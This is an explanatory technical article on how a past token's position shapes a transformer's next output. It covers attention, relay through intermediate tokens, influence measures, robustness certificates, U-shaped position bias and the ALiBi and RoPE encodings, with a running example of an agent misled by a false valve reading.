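# How the position of past tokens affects a transformer's output

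## How past tokens reach the output, and how influence is measured

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens are pieces of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Most large language models are transformers, and many now run as agents, repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The context is all the tokens a transformer can use when it produces its next output. An agent's context runs from the first instruction to the latest sensor reading.

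How strongly a token in the context affects the output depends on its content and its position. In a chatbot this mostly affects the quality of answers, but in an agent it also affects safety, because an old token can contain wrong information, such as a false reading. It is therefore important to know how long a false reading keeps affecting the agent's actions, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that time.

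An observation is what an agent receives from its environment at one step, such as a sensor reading or a tool result, written into the context. A corrupted observation is one that is false, stale, missing or altered by an adversary. For example, an agent running a pumping station might receive the sensor reading "valve 3 closed" when the valve is open. Suppose the reading takes 30 tokens, including its timestamp and formatting, and each later step adds 300. After ten steps, 3,000 newer tokens separate the reading from the next action, and after a hundred steps, 30,000 do. The reading is then about 0.1% of the context, but its effect may not have shrunk in proportion.

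### Inside the model

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design as a translation system whose encoder and decoder each had six layers, with vectors of 512 numbers. Later language models kept only the decoder and made it much deeper. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

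For attention, the model multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current query with a past key, divided by a scaling factor, gives a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

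Here *i* is the current position, *j* is a past one, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. Because the weights sum to one, more weight on one token means less on the rest. Since an exponential is never zero, every past token gets some weight, however small. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The sums stop at position *i* because the causal mask sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the token it has to predict. The mask also makes the vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so they never change as the context grows. If an agent's second sensor reports ten steps later that valve 3 is open, the correction can affect everything after it but cannot change what the model computed at the false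 reading.

Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they started from. The running sum at each position is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, in which a head reads from one token's stream and writes to another's, and what a layer adds persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between a transformer's components across layers and positions. Within one pass through the model, a past token can therefore affect the next output only through attention heads that read its stream or the streams of tokens it has already affected.

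Modern models normalise the stream before each component reads it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square. The same addition therefore has less effect when the stream is already large. Attention by itself does not depend on the order of past tokens, because shuffling the keys together with their values leaves the weighted sum above unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding, a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines, to each token's vector. Many later designs build position into the attention logits.

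At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary item, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The program keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. When a setting changes partway through, the program usually appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier text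 as it was.

An observation that enters this loop therefore stays in the context, along with the model's own reasoning and tool calls, unless the agent shortens the context. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the context with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation, which is called compaction. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise its history, and Anthropic also describes a lighter variant that only clears old tool results. Clearing would remove the 30 tokens of the valve reading but keep the sentence in which the agent concluded that it could start the pump.

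### Three routes from an old token to a new action

The most obvious route is direct attention. A head at the last position puts weight on the valve reading and copies something from it.

The second is relay, in which tokens after the reading attend to it and take up part of its content, and the last position then attends to those tokens. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of indirect paths between two tokens their runway. With 300 tokens in between, there are 300 paths through one intermediate token and 44,850 through two, and a deep model has enough layers for much longer paths. The last position has little control over what reaches it this way. It can lower its own weight on the valve reading, but when it attends to an intermediate token, it takes in the whole mixture and cannot subtract the part that came from the reading.

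Experiments show that models rely on relay. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a vision-language model that computes an internal pointer at one token and uses it at a later colon token, where sixteen heads fetch it. Blocking those heads from attending to the text tokens left the model's answer unchanged in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) corrupted the hidden states of the middle pieces of words that span several tokens. The paper's score for the assembled word at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words, although each relay carried less in the longer words. If the same holds over longer stretches, many weak relays can together have a strong effect that nobody would find by testing them one at a time.

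Relay through other tokens also makes it harder to block a token's influence. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question at every text layer. The question's content could still reach the answer position in two hops, through the punctuation and other tokens in between, so the paper treats its result as the contribution of direct attention alone.

The third route, the text path, runs outside the network. After reading "valve 3 closed", the agent writes "valve 3 is closed, starting pump 2" and starts the pump. That sentence is now part of the context, newer than the reading and in the agent's own words. Because the pump is also running, later pressure readings reflect the mistake even though they are all accurate.

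Deletion separates the routes by which the reading affects the output. Deleting the reading and recomputing everything after it removes both direct attention and relay but leaves the text path. If the program drops only the reading's stored keys and values and keeps the stored vectors of later tokens, it removes direct attention but leaves both relay and the text path.

### Measures of influence

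Influence is how much the output changes when a given past token changes. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give very different results.

Attention weight is the cheapest measure, since the model computes it anyway. It ignores the value vector. Suppose one head sees two tokens, with logits 2.2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. Let the values be single numbers, 0.01 for the first token and 5 for the second:

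$$o = 0.9\times 0.01 + 0.1\times 5 = 0.009 + 0.5 = 0.509$$

The first token receives nine tenths of the attention but supplies less than 2% of the output. Setting its value to zero, or doubling it, changes the result by 0.009. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. BERT's separator tokens received very large attention weights, but their transformed value vectors were small, so the two tended to cancel. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

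In the two-token sum, changing the first token's content hardly affects the output, but deleting the token raises the output from 0.509 to 5, because softmax then assigns all the weight to the second token. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention whatever their content, can work this way. In the pumping station example, changing the reading and removing it are therefore separate tests that may give very different results.

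Attention rollout tries to account for relay. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averaged each layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplied the results across layers:

$$P=\left(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A^{(L)}\right)\cdots\left(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A^{(1)}\right)$$

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. At the top layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a pretrained sentiment model, the rank correlations with gradients were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, both too weak to be much use. Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that with such a mask, rollout will be biased toward the first tokens unless the bias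 is corrected.

Rollout's fixed half-and-half mixture is a weakness. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with influence profiles, which show average influence as a function of position, over 30 combinations of model and dataset. They measured the profiles using gradients. The half-and-half version had an average distance of 0.60 from the profiles, where 0 is a perfect match, barely better than the 0.62 without residual connections. When they estimated the mixture for each layer from the model itself, the distance fell to 0.09. Rollout can therefore describe an average profile well, given the right mixture, but it is a model of how information spreads and does not measure the effect of one reading on one action.

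The gradient norm is the length of the vector of derivatives of an output score or probability with respect to a token's input vector. It covers influence through direct attention, relay, values and feed-forward networks. However, it only describes the effect of very small changes to the input vector. Replacing "closed" with "open" is a larger change, and the gradient can be near zero even when such a replacement would change the output substantially. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) reduce this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, though they still call the result an approximation.

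Removing the token and comparing the outputs comes closer to answering the question people usually have. But the text without the token may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and Ferrando and colleagues list this as a weakness of the method. Removal can also hide the influence of information that appears more than once. If the agent has copied "valve 3 closed" into its notes, deleting the original may change nothing, which could be mistaken for evidence that the false belief has no effect. For the pumping station, swapping "closed" for "open" at the same length and position is a better test than deletion.

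Measuring influence requires a way to quantify how much any given change affects the output. For probability distributions, one such measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For example, if the agent starts the pump with probability 0.80, inspects the valve with 0.15 and waits with 0.05 given the false reading, and the probabilities would be 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 given the true reading, the total variation is (0.70 + 0.55 + 0.15)/2 = 0.70. No outcome, or set of outcomes, changes in probability by more than 0.70. Total variation is easy to interpret, but it can understate a change in an agent that always takes its most probable action. If the probabilities of two actions go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the total variation is only 0.02, but the agent's decision flips. Total variation also does not account for stakes, so a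 swap of probabilities between two harmless actions counts as much as the same swap between pump on and pump off.

Finally, one can place a fact at different positions and count correct answers. Users notice this accuracy by position, but Rahimi and colleagues point out that it depends on the difficulty of the task and of handling a long context, as well as on the model's own bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their influence profiles and task accuracy to future work.

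### What a certificate adds

Studies that use these measures mostly report averages over many texts. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that the output or behaviour stays within stated limits for every perturbation in a stated set. For the valve, the set might be all possible 30-token replacements for the reading, and the limit might be a total variation of at most 0.01 in the next action. Testing cannot prove this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>150</sup> possible 30-token readings, and an adversary needs only one that breaks the limit.

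Lee and Clark prove an upper bound that looks like a step in this direction. Over *r* layers, the sensitivity of the vector at position *d* to the vector at an earlier position *s* is at most

$$C^{\,r}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{r-1}\left(I+A^{(L+t)}\right)\right)_{ds}$$

where *L* is the layer at which the count starts. The product adds up every direct and relayed path. As a tool for understanding how information flows, this is useful. It is no certificate, because the theorem gives no value for the constant *C*, and the attention matrices *A* themselves depend on the tokens that an adversary would change. It is also likely to be very loose. Each row of *I + A* sums to 2, so over 30 layers the entries in a row of the product sum to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, even if *C* is 1. Such bounds have a poor record in the theory of graph neural networks, from which this one descends. Lee (2025), in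 *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, notes that researchers there regard this kind of sensitivity as the most faithful measure available and almost never use the bounds directly, because they are impractical at scale.

Certifying each single action does not certify the whole run. Suppose a certificate guarantees that, with the rest of the context fixed, no change to the reading shifts the next action's distribution by more than 0.01 in total variation. A false reading could still add a 1% chance at every step that the agent starts the pump against an open valve, and the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps would then be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The guarantee also stops applying as soon as one action differs, because the rest of the context is no longer fixed. From then on, the two runs have different commands, replies and reasoning in their contexts,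 hundreds of tokens per step. The certificate covers only changes to the 30 tokens of the reading, so it doesn't cover influence through the text path.

A certificate of no change at all extends to the whole trajectory without further argument, provided it covers every context along the way. The first action is the same, so the second context differs only in the reading, so the second action is the same, and so on. If the certificate allows any change, a separate argument about the whole trajectory is needed, including how the pumping station responds to a wrong command.

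## Why depth favours the first tokens and residual connections favour the last

Researchers understand the average influence of past tokens much better than the worst case, which a certificate has to cover. In many trained language models, the first tokens and the most recent ones affect the next output more, on average, than the tokens in between, so influence plotted against position is roughly U-shaped. Simplified models with only a causal mask and residual connections also produce a U, whatever the text is about. Researchers disagree about how far this explains the profiles of real models.

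### A four-token example

If every position in a four-token context attends equally to itself and everything before it, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and token 4 gives 1/4 to each of the four. The vector at position 4 predicts the next token. If we ignore the value matrices and the feed-forward networks, each input has a share of 0.25 in that vector after one layer.

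In the second layer, position 4 again takes a quarter from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, while token 1 makes up a half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its share of the output is therefore

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.521$$

Token 4's input is present only at position 4, so its share falls to 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.063. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.271 and 0.146. The attention weights don't favour early tokens. Token 1 gets the largest share because relay gives it four two-step paths to the output, while token 4 has only one.

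If we add residual connections, so that each layer's output is half the old vector and half the result of attention, the shares of tokens 1 to 4 already form a U after two layers: 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. The residual connections alone carry a quarter of the final mixture through both layers, and all of that quarter is token 4's own input.

The table adds some deeper stacks. The attention share, λ, is the fraction of each layer's output that comes from attention, and the rest comes through the residual connection.

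| Layers | λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

With equal mixing (λ = 0.5), residual connections preserve the U-shaped profile for only four layers. From the fifth layer on, influence falls steadily from the first token to the last. The sum of the attention shares λ over all layers matters more than the number of layers. For example, ten layers with λ = 0.1 give a profile much like that of two layers with λ = 0.5, and the sum is 1 in both cases.

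### Without residual connections, the first token takes over

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that influence also collapses onto the first token when attention depends on content. Their Theorem 4.1 covers a stack of single-head causal attention layers with no residual connections, feed-forward networks or positional encodings. Let *P<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of input token *j* in the vector at position *i* after *t* layers. For every token after the first,

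$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

where *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. As layers are added, the share of every later token shrinks to zero and the share of the first token approaches 1, at every position and whatever the first token happens to be.

The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices up to any depth does too. Together these assumptions keep the logits within a fixed range. After softmax, the weight each position places on the first token is therefore at least some minimum *ε* in every layer.

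Influence can be modelled as a random walk that starts at the last position and, at each layer, steps to one of the positions that its current position attends to. The causal mask prevents it from moving to a later token. At every layer it has at least a probability *ε* of stepping to token 1, and it then stays there because token 1 attends only to itself. Wu and colleagues trace the collapse to softmax because a function that can set weights to exactly zero, such as ReLU, could cut off the path to token 1.

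Wu and colleagues also analysed a prefix mask, under which the first *K* tokens can all attend to one another. Influence then collapses onto those *K* tokens as a group, and each keeps a share that does not vanish. A token can therefore keep its influence without being first, provided every position can reach it, directly or through other tokens.

The theorem gives the direction of the drift but says very little about its speed. If the logits lie between −5 and 5 and the context has 2,000 tokens, the smallest weight that softmax can assign is about *e*<sup>−10</sup>/2,000, or 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. With that value of *ε*, the bound allows the second token to keep half its share for about 30 million layers. The table shows that uniform attention collapses in about ten layers, so the true speed depends on the attention patterns, and the theorem assumes almost nothing about them.

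Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the label that belongs to a given item among eight pairs of items and labels. During training, the correct pair was equally likely to be in any position. They then tested the networks with identical items at two positions, and compared their accuracy when the earlier one was correct and when the later one was. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly, with or without a positional encoding. This fits the theorem. It is also a better guide than the bound to what happens at realistic depths, although these networks are far simpler than a language model.

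### A U before any training

Residual connections are the obvious reason trained language models do not collapse onto the first token. Lee describes them as slowing the mixing of information between tokens. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) worked out their effect in a network with random weights.

Uniform attention is a good approximation there. The dot product of a random query with a random key is close to zero in a wide network, so softmax gives every past token nearly the same weight. The four-token example is thus a small version of Chowdhury's model, which has an exact formula for any number of tokens and layers. For a long context the formula becomes simpler. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let *H* be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence is

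$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

A density of 1 means an even share. With one layer the density is 1 everywhere. With more layers it grows without limit toward the start and falls to zero at the end. In a deep network, the factorial makes the density near the middle extremely small, about 8 × 10<sup>−27</sup> at the midpoint with 24 layers.

With residual connections the density becomes

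$$\rho_H(x)=(1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}$$

The first term is a spike at the last token. It comes from influence that passed through the residual connection in every layer. In the sum, *r* is the number of layers in which influence passed through attention instead.

Chowdhury acknowledges that these mixed paths raise the middle, but still describes it as a dead zone of order 1/(*H* − 1)!. The formula gives a much milder dip, because its *r* = 1 term is the same at every position and contains no large factorial. With 24 layers and λ = 0.1, the last token has about 8% of all influence, and the density at the midpoint is 0.46, nearly half an even share. In a context of 2,048 tokens, the last token has about 350 times the influence of a token in the middle. With λ = 0.5, the last token's share shrinks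 to 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, about the same as a single middle token's, and the rise at the right of the U almost disappears. So the factorially small middle describes the network without residual connections, and the shape of the U depends heavily on λ.

To test the theory, Chowdhury filled a 24-layer language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with random weights and measured gradient norms over 2,048 tokens. The profile was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the prediction. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, was only 0.02. Neither measure is very sensitive to the depth of the dip. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence, which shows the depth more clearly, was about 100, much closer to the mild dip than to the factorial one. Removing RoPE, the model's rotary positional encoding, made almost no difference,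 because rotating a random vector gives another vector from the same distribution. Two versions of GPT-2, with 12 and 24 layers and a different kind of positional encoding, produced profiles with the same overall shape before training.

This is good evidence that, at least in these models, a U can form without training. The effect of training is harder to interpret. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaged over 200 texts, the ratio between peak and trough rose tenfold, to about 1,000. This increase suggests that training deepened the U, possibly because nearby words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. Chowdhury interprets it as showing that ordinary training does not overcome the initial bias. When Chowdhury trained a fresh copy for 100 steps on single texts, the middle sank further relative to the last token, but such a short run is weak evidence about full pretraining.

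Training also spread the right arm, which had been a spike on the last token, over the last 10–15% of the context. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, sharp peaks of influence appeared at the joins in the pretrained model but not in the untrained one.

For an agent, it matters how many of the most recent tokens get extra influence. The last token before an action is often just formatting, such as a marker that opens the agent's turn. If only that token benefited from the residual connection, the newest sensor reading would have no advantage over one from ten steps earlier. A recency bias that covers a whole observation has to come from something else, such as learned attention or positional encodings that favour recent tokens.

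### How much each layer mixes

Real networks do not have the same attention share in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore estimate it layer by layer from the sizes of the vectors involved:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{Attn}^{(t)}\rVert-\lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert}$$

Here *X*<sup>(*t*−1)</sup> and *X*<sup>(*t*)</sup> are the residual streams before and after attention in layer *t*, and Attn<sup>(*t*)</sup> is what attention adds. If the stream has size 10 and attention adds a vector of size 1 in the same direction, λ is (11 + 1 − 10)/22, or about 0.09. If the added vector points the opposite way, λ is zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues use these shares in attention rollout instead of the fixed half-and-half mixture to calculate how much each input contributes to the last position.

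Three factors provably affect how influence is distributed between the first and last tokens. Each additional layer moves influence towards the first tokens or leaves it unchanged. Giving the residual connection a larger share of each layer's output moves influence towards the last tokens, as does a positional encoding that favours recent tokens, such as ALiBi, which lowers each attention logit in proportion to distance.

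The proofs assume that later positions generally attend to later tokens. More exactly, for any cutoff in the context, an earlier position must put at least as much weight on the tokens before the cutoff as a later position does. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked this on attention patterns averaged over many texts. The assumption failed in about 0.42% of comparisons for models with RoPE and almost never for models with ALiBi. On a single text, a head that looks up one sensor reading could easily violate it.

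In very deep networks, the sum of the attention shares determines whether influence forms a U or collapses onto the first token. Later tokens keep some influence if λ<sub>*t*</sub> shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay finite as layers are added, as with 1/*t*². Otherwise the sum grows without limit and all influence ends up on the first token, as eventually happens with any constant λ, however small. This result, Theorem 5.5, relies on assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, plus a limit on how much positional encodings can change the logits. It generalises their theorem, which is the case λ = 1.

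The models that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested have between 28 and 80 layers, so the sum is finite and neither limit is reached. The theorem still explains why a fixed attention share of one half works badly in deep networks, since those shares add up to 40 over 80 layers.

The evidence comes from ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, each run on three collections of text. As Section 1 reported, the average distance from the measured gradient profiles was 0.09 with estimated shares, compared with about 0.6 with the fixed mixture or with no residual connections. These are Wasserstein distances as fractions of the context length, so in a context of 256 tokens, 0.09 means moving influence by about 23 tokens on average, and 0.6 means moving it by about 150. With estimated shares, the distance ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. The results were similar when Herasimchyk and colleagues blanked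 out one token at a time instead of using gradients. The average distance was then 0.10 with estimated shares, compared with 0.63 and 0.64 for the two alternatives.

Chowdhury objects that an argument about architecture is partly circular if it uses attention shares from trained networks. The objection is partly right. The shares are calculated without any measurement of influence, so their match with the measured profiles is a real prediction. But the sizes of the vectors come from training, so the match cannot show that the U is independent of training. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues at least removed all content from the attention logits, leaving only the mask and the fixed distance penalty. They could not do this for the RoPE models, because RoPE rotates queries and keys that carry content, so they averaged the attention that the trained models computed. The good fit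 for ALiBi models is therefore stronger evidence for an architectural explanation.

More direct evidence comes from an intervention by Herasimchyk and colleagues, who multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. They had first used rollout to predict that weaker attention would move influence from the first 26 tokens to the last 26, and that stronger attention would do the reverse. The average shift was in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although in four of them the confidence interval included zero. The predicted sizes were often far off. In MPT-7B, which uses ALiBi, scaling attention by 0.8 raised the share of the last 26 tokens by 1.6 percentage points instead of the predicted 8.9. One likely reason is that the intervention also changes what later layers attend to, while the prediction holds their attention patterns fixed. The balance between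 attention and residual connections therefore does affect a trained model's influence profile, but rollout predicts the size of the effect poorly.

Most of these fits use only 256 tokens. In another test, with 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, estimated shares still gave the closest fit in every model, with distances of 0.04 to 0.16. The advantage was sometimes tiny, as in BLOOM-7B1, another ALiBi model, where the distance was 0.14 with estimated shares and 0.15 with the fixed mixture. In the pumping station example, the valve reading is further back than the longest of these contexts after only ten steps.

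### Whether the U is inevitable

Chowdhury calls the loss of information in the middle "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers". Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, use short counterexamples to argue that neither causal masking nor residual connections force a U-shaped pattern of influence. They measure influence by the squared length of the gradient at each input position.

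If a network has a causal mask but all its value matrices are zero, attention moves no information, so the mask gives early tokens no advantage. In a network made only of residual connections, with a loss that counts errors at all positions equally, as in ordinary training, each position's sensitivity passes straight back to its own input, so the influence profile is flat. Residual connections preserve an emphasis on the end of the context, but that emphasis has to come from where the model's output is read.

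Neither case casts much doubt on the U in an agent. No useful language model has value matrices of zero. The first token of an agent's next action depends only on the vector at the last position, so the emphasis on the end is always there. Huan and Yuan got a U under such conditions when they simulated a small linear network with 48 positions and uniform causal attention, and placed 85% of the output's weight on the last token. The average density of influence was 3.23 in the first fifth of the context, 0.14 in the middle three fifths and 1.35 in the last fifth.

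Their point about cancellation is more serious. Suppose that residual connections contribute sensitivities of 1, ½ and 1 at the start, middle and end of the context, and that attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Squaring either set gives 1, ¼ and 1, which is U-shaped. But the sensitivities add before they are squared, and their sums are 0, 1 and 0, so all the influence is in the middle. Rollout cannot represent this because its shares are never negative, whereas the vectors in a real network can point in opposite directions and cancel. The close fits of Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that cancellation does not usually reverse the average profile, but they do not rule out a reversal for a particular text.

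Training data can also matter. In the small networks of Wu and colleagues, accuracy was U-shaped across positions only when the network had a positional encoding and the training data placed the answer sometimes at the first position and sometimes at the last. No U appeared when the answer's position was random, or fixed at the start, middle or end. Wu and colleagues ask whether natural language, which often places important information at the beginning or end, has a similar effect on large models. If it does, architecture and data both favour the beginning and end, and their effects are hard to separate by measuring a trained model. However, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, and neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues show that a U-shaped pattern of influence causes a U-shaped pattern of accuracy.

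A causal transformer with residual connections usually starts with a U-shaped profile of influence, and training can reshape it. Herasimchyk and colleagues claim no more than this, and they give a three-token example in which the middle token has the most influence. Token 3 gives 98% of its attention to token 2, and token 2 gives 99% to itself. When the attention shares add up to 2 over many thin layers, tokens 1, 2 and 3 have 2%, 84% and 14% of the influence on the output. This attention pattern satisfies the assumption behind all three forces. A false valve reading in the middle of the context can therefore dominate the next action if later positions attend to it strongly, even in a model whose average profile is a perfect U.

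## How positional encodings favour recent tokens

A positional encoding that changes the attention logits according to distance can favour a whole recent observation, whereas residual connections favour only the last token. ALiBi does this with a fixed penalty that grows with distance. RoPE, which most current language models use, also makes the logits depend on distance, but researchers disagree about whether it favours recent tokens.

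### ALiBi

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", so that models trained on short texts could process longer ones. Each head subtracts a penalty from the logit in proportion to the distance between the current position *i* and the past position *j*:

$$\ell_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m\,(i-j)$$

The slope *m* differs between heads and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but the resulting models did not handle longer texts well.

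Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the penalty multiplies a token's weight, before normalisation, by *e*<sup>−*m*·distance</sup>:

| Distance in tokens | Steepest head (*m* = 1/2) | Shallowest head (*m* = 1/256) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 7 × 10<sup>−66</sup> | 0.31 |
| 3,000 | 4 × 10<sup>−652</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 30,000 | practically 0 | 1 × 10<sup>−51</sup> |

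The factor halves every 1.4 tokens in the steepest head and every 177 tokens in the shallowest. Content can still outweigh the penalty if its logit is high enough. Suppose the valve reading is 3,000 tokens back and all newer tokens match the current query equally well. For one token of the reading to get half of the shallowest head's attention, its content logit has to be about 17 higher than theirs. Of that, 11.7 cancels the penalty and the rest offsets the newer tokens' combined weight. In the steepest head, the logit has to be about 1,500 higher.

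The penalty in one layer does not translate directly into a penalty for the whole network, because relay costs nothing extra. Two hops of 1,500 tokens incur the same total penalty as one hop of 3,000, and there are many places to stop on the way. Wu and colleagues proved that in a stack of *t* + 1 layers with one slope and no residual connections, influence at distance *x* is of the order of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

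which peaks at *x* = *t*/(*e<sup>m</sup>* − 1). With 31 layers, the peak is 46 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 and about 7,700 tokens back for 1/256. Real ALiBi models have steep and shallow heads in every layer, and residual connections let influence skip most of the hops. If attention supplies a tenth of each layer's output, the eight heads contribute equally and content plays no part, influence travels back only about 200 tokens on average.

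This fits a finding in *Receptive Field Alignment Enables Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, 2022) that ALiBi models do not use tokens further back than the length of their training texts. Chi attributes this to ALiBi's distance penalty acting like a window. An ALiBi model can therefore predict text well at the end of a long context while ignoring most of it.

### RoPE and the argument for decay

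Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced RoPE. It splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance between the two tokens matters. If a query arrow and a key arrow have lengths |*q*| and |*k*| and start at an angle *φ* to each other, their contribution to the logit, before scaling, is

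$$|q|\,|k|\cos\bigl(\varphi+g\,(i-j)\bigr)$$

where *g* is the speed of rotation. The logit adds up the contributions of all pairs. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000.

If two arrows of length 1 start out aligned, the contribution from the fastest pair falls from 1 to −0.99 after three tokens and returns to 0.96 after six. The contribution from the slowest pair is still 0.96 after 3,000 tokens but reaches −0.99 after 30,000. In Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, the slowest pair turns more slowly, at about 1/500,000 radians per token, so its contribution is still 0.998 after 30,000 tokens.

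Su and colleagues argued that RoPE weakens the dependence between tokens as they get further apart. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so at long distances their arrows point in many directions and their contributions tend to cancel. *CoCA* (2023) writes out the inequality behind this:

$$|\ell(s)|\le\Bigl(\max_j|h_{j+1}-h_j|\Bigr)\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1}|S_{j+1}|$$

Here *s* is the distance, *d* is the length of a query, *h<sub>j</sub>* is the product of the *j*-th query and key pairs, written as complex numbers, and *S<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of the first *j* rotations. *CoMemo* (2025) derives the inequality by rewriting the logit in terms of these sums and applying the triangle inequality. The sums are as large as possible at distance zero, where all rotations point the same way, and shrink as the rotations spread out.

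However, this is only an upper limit, and *ID-Align* (2025) notes that it is not tight. A logit can rise with distance even as the limit falls. Cancellation also pushes logits toward zero, not toward minus infinity, so a distant token can still get more attention than nearby tokens with negative logits.

### The case against decay

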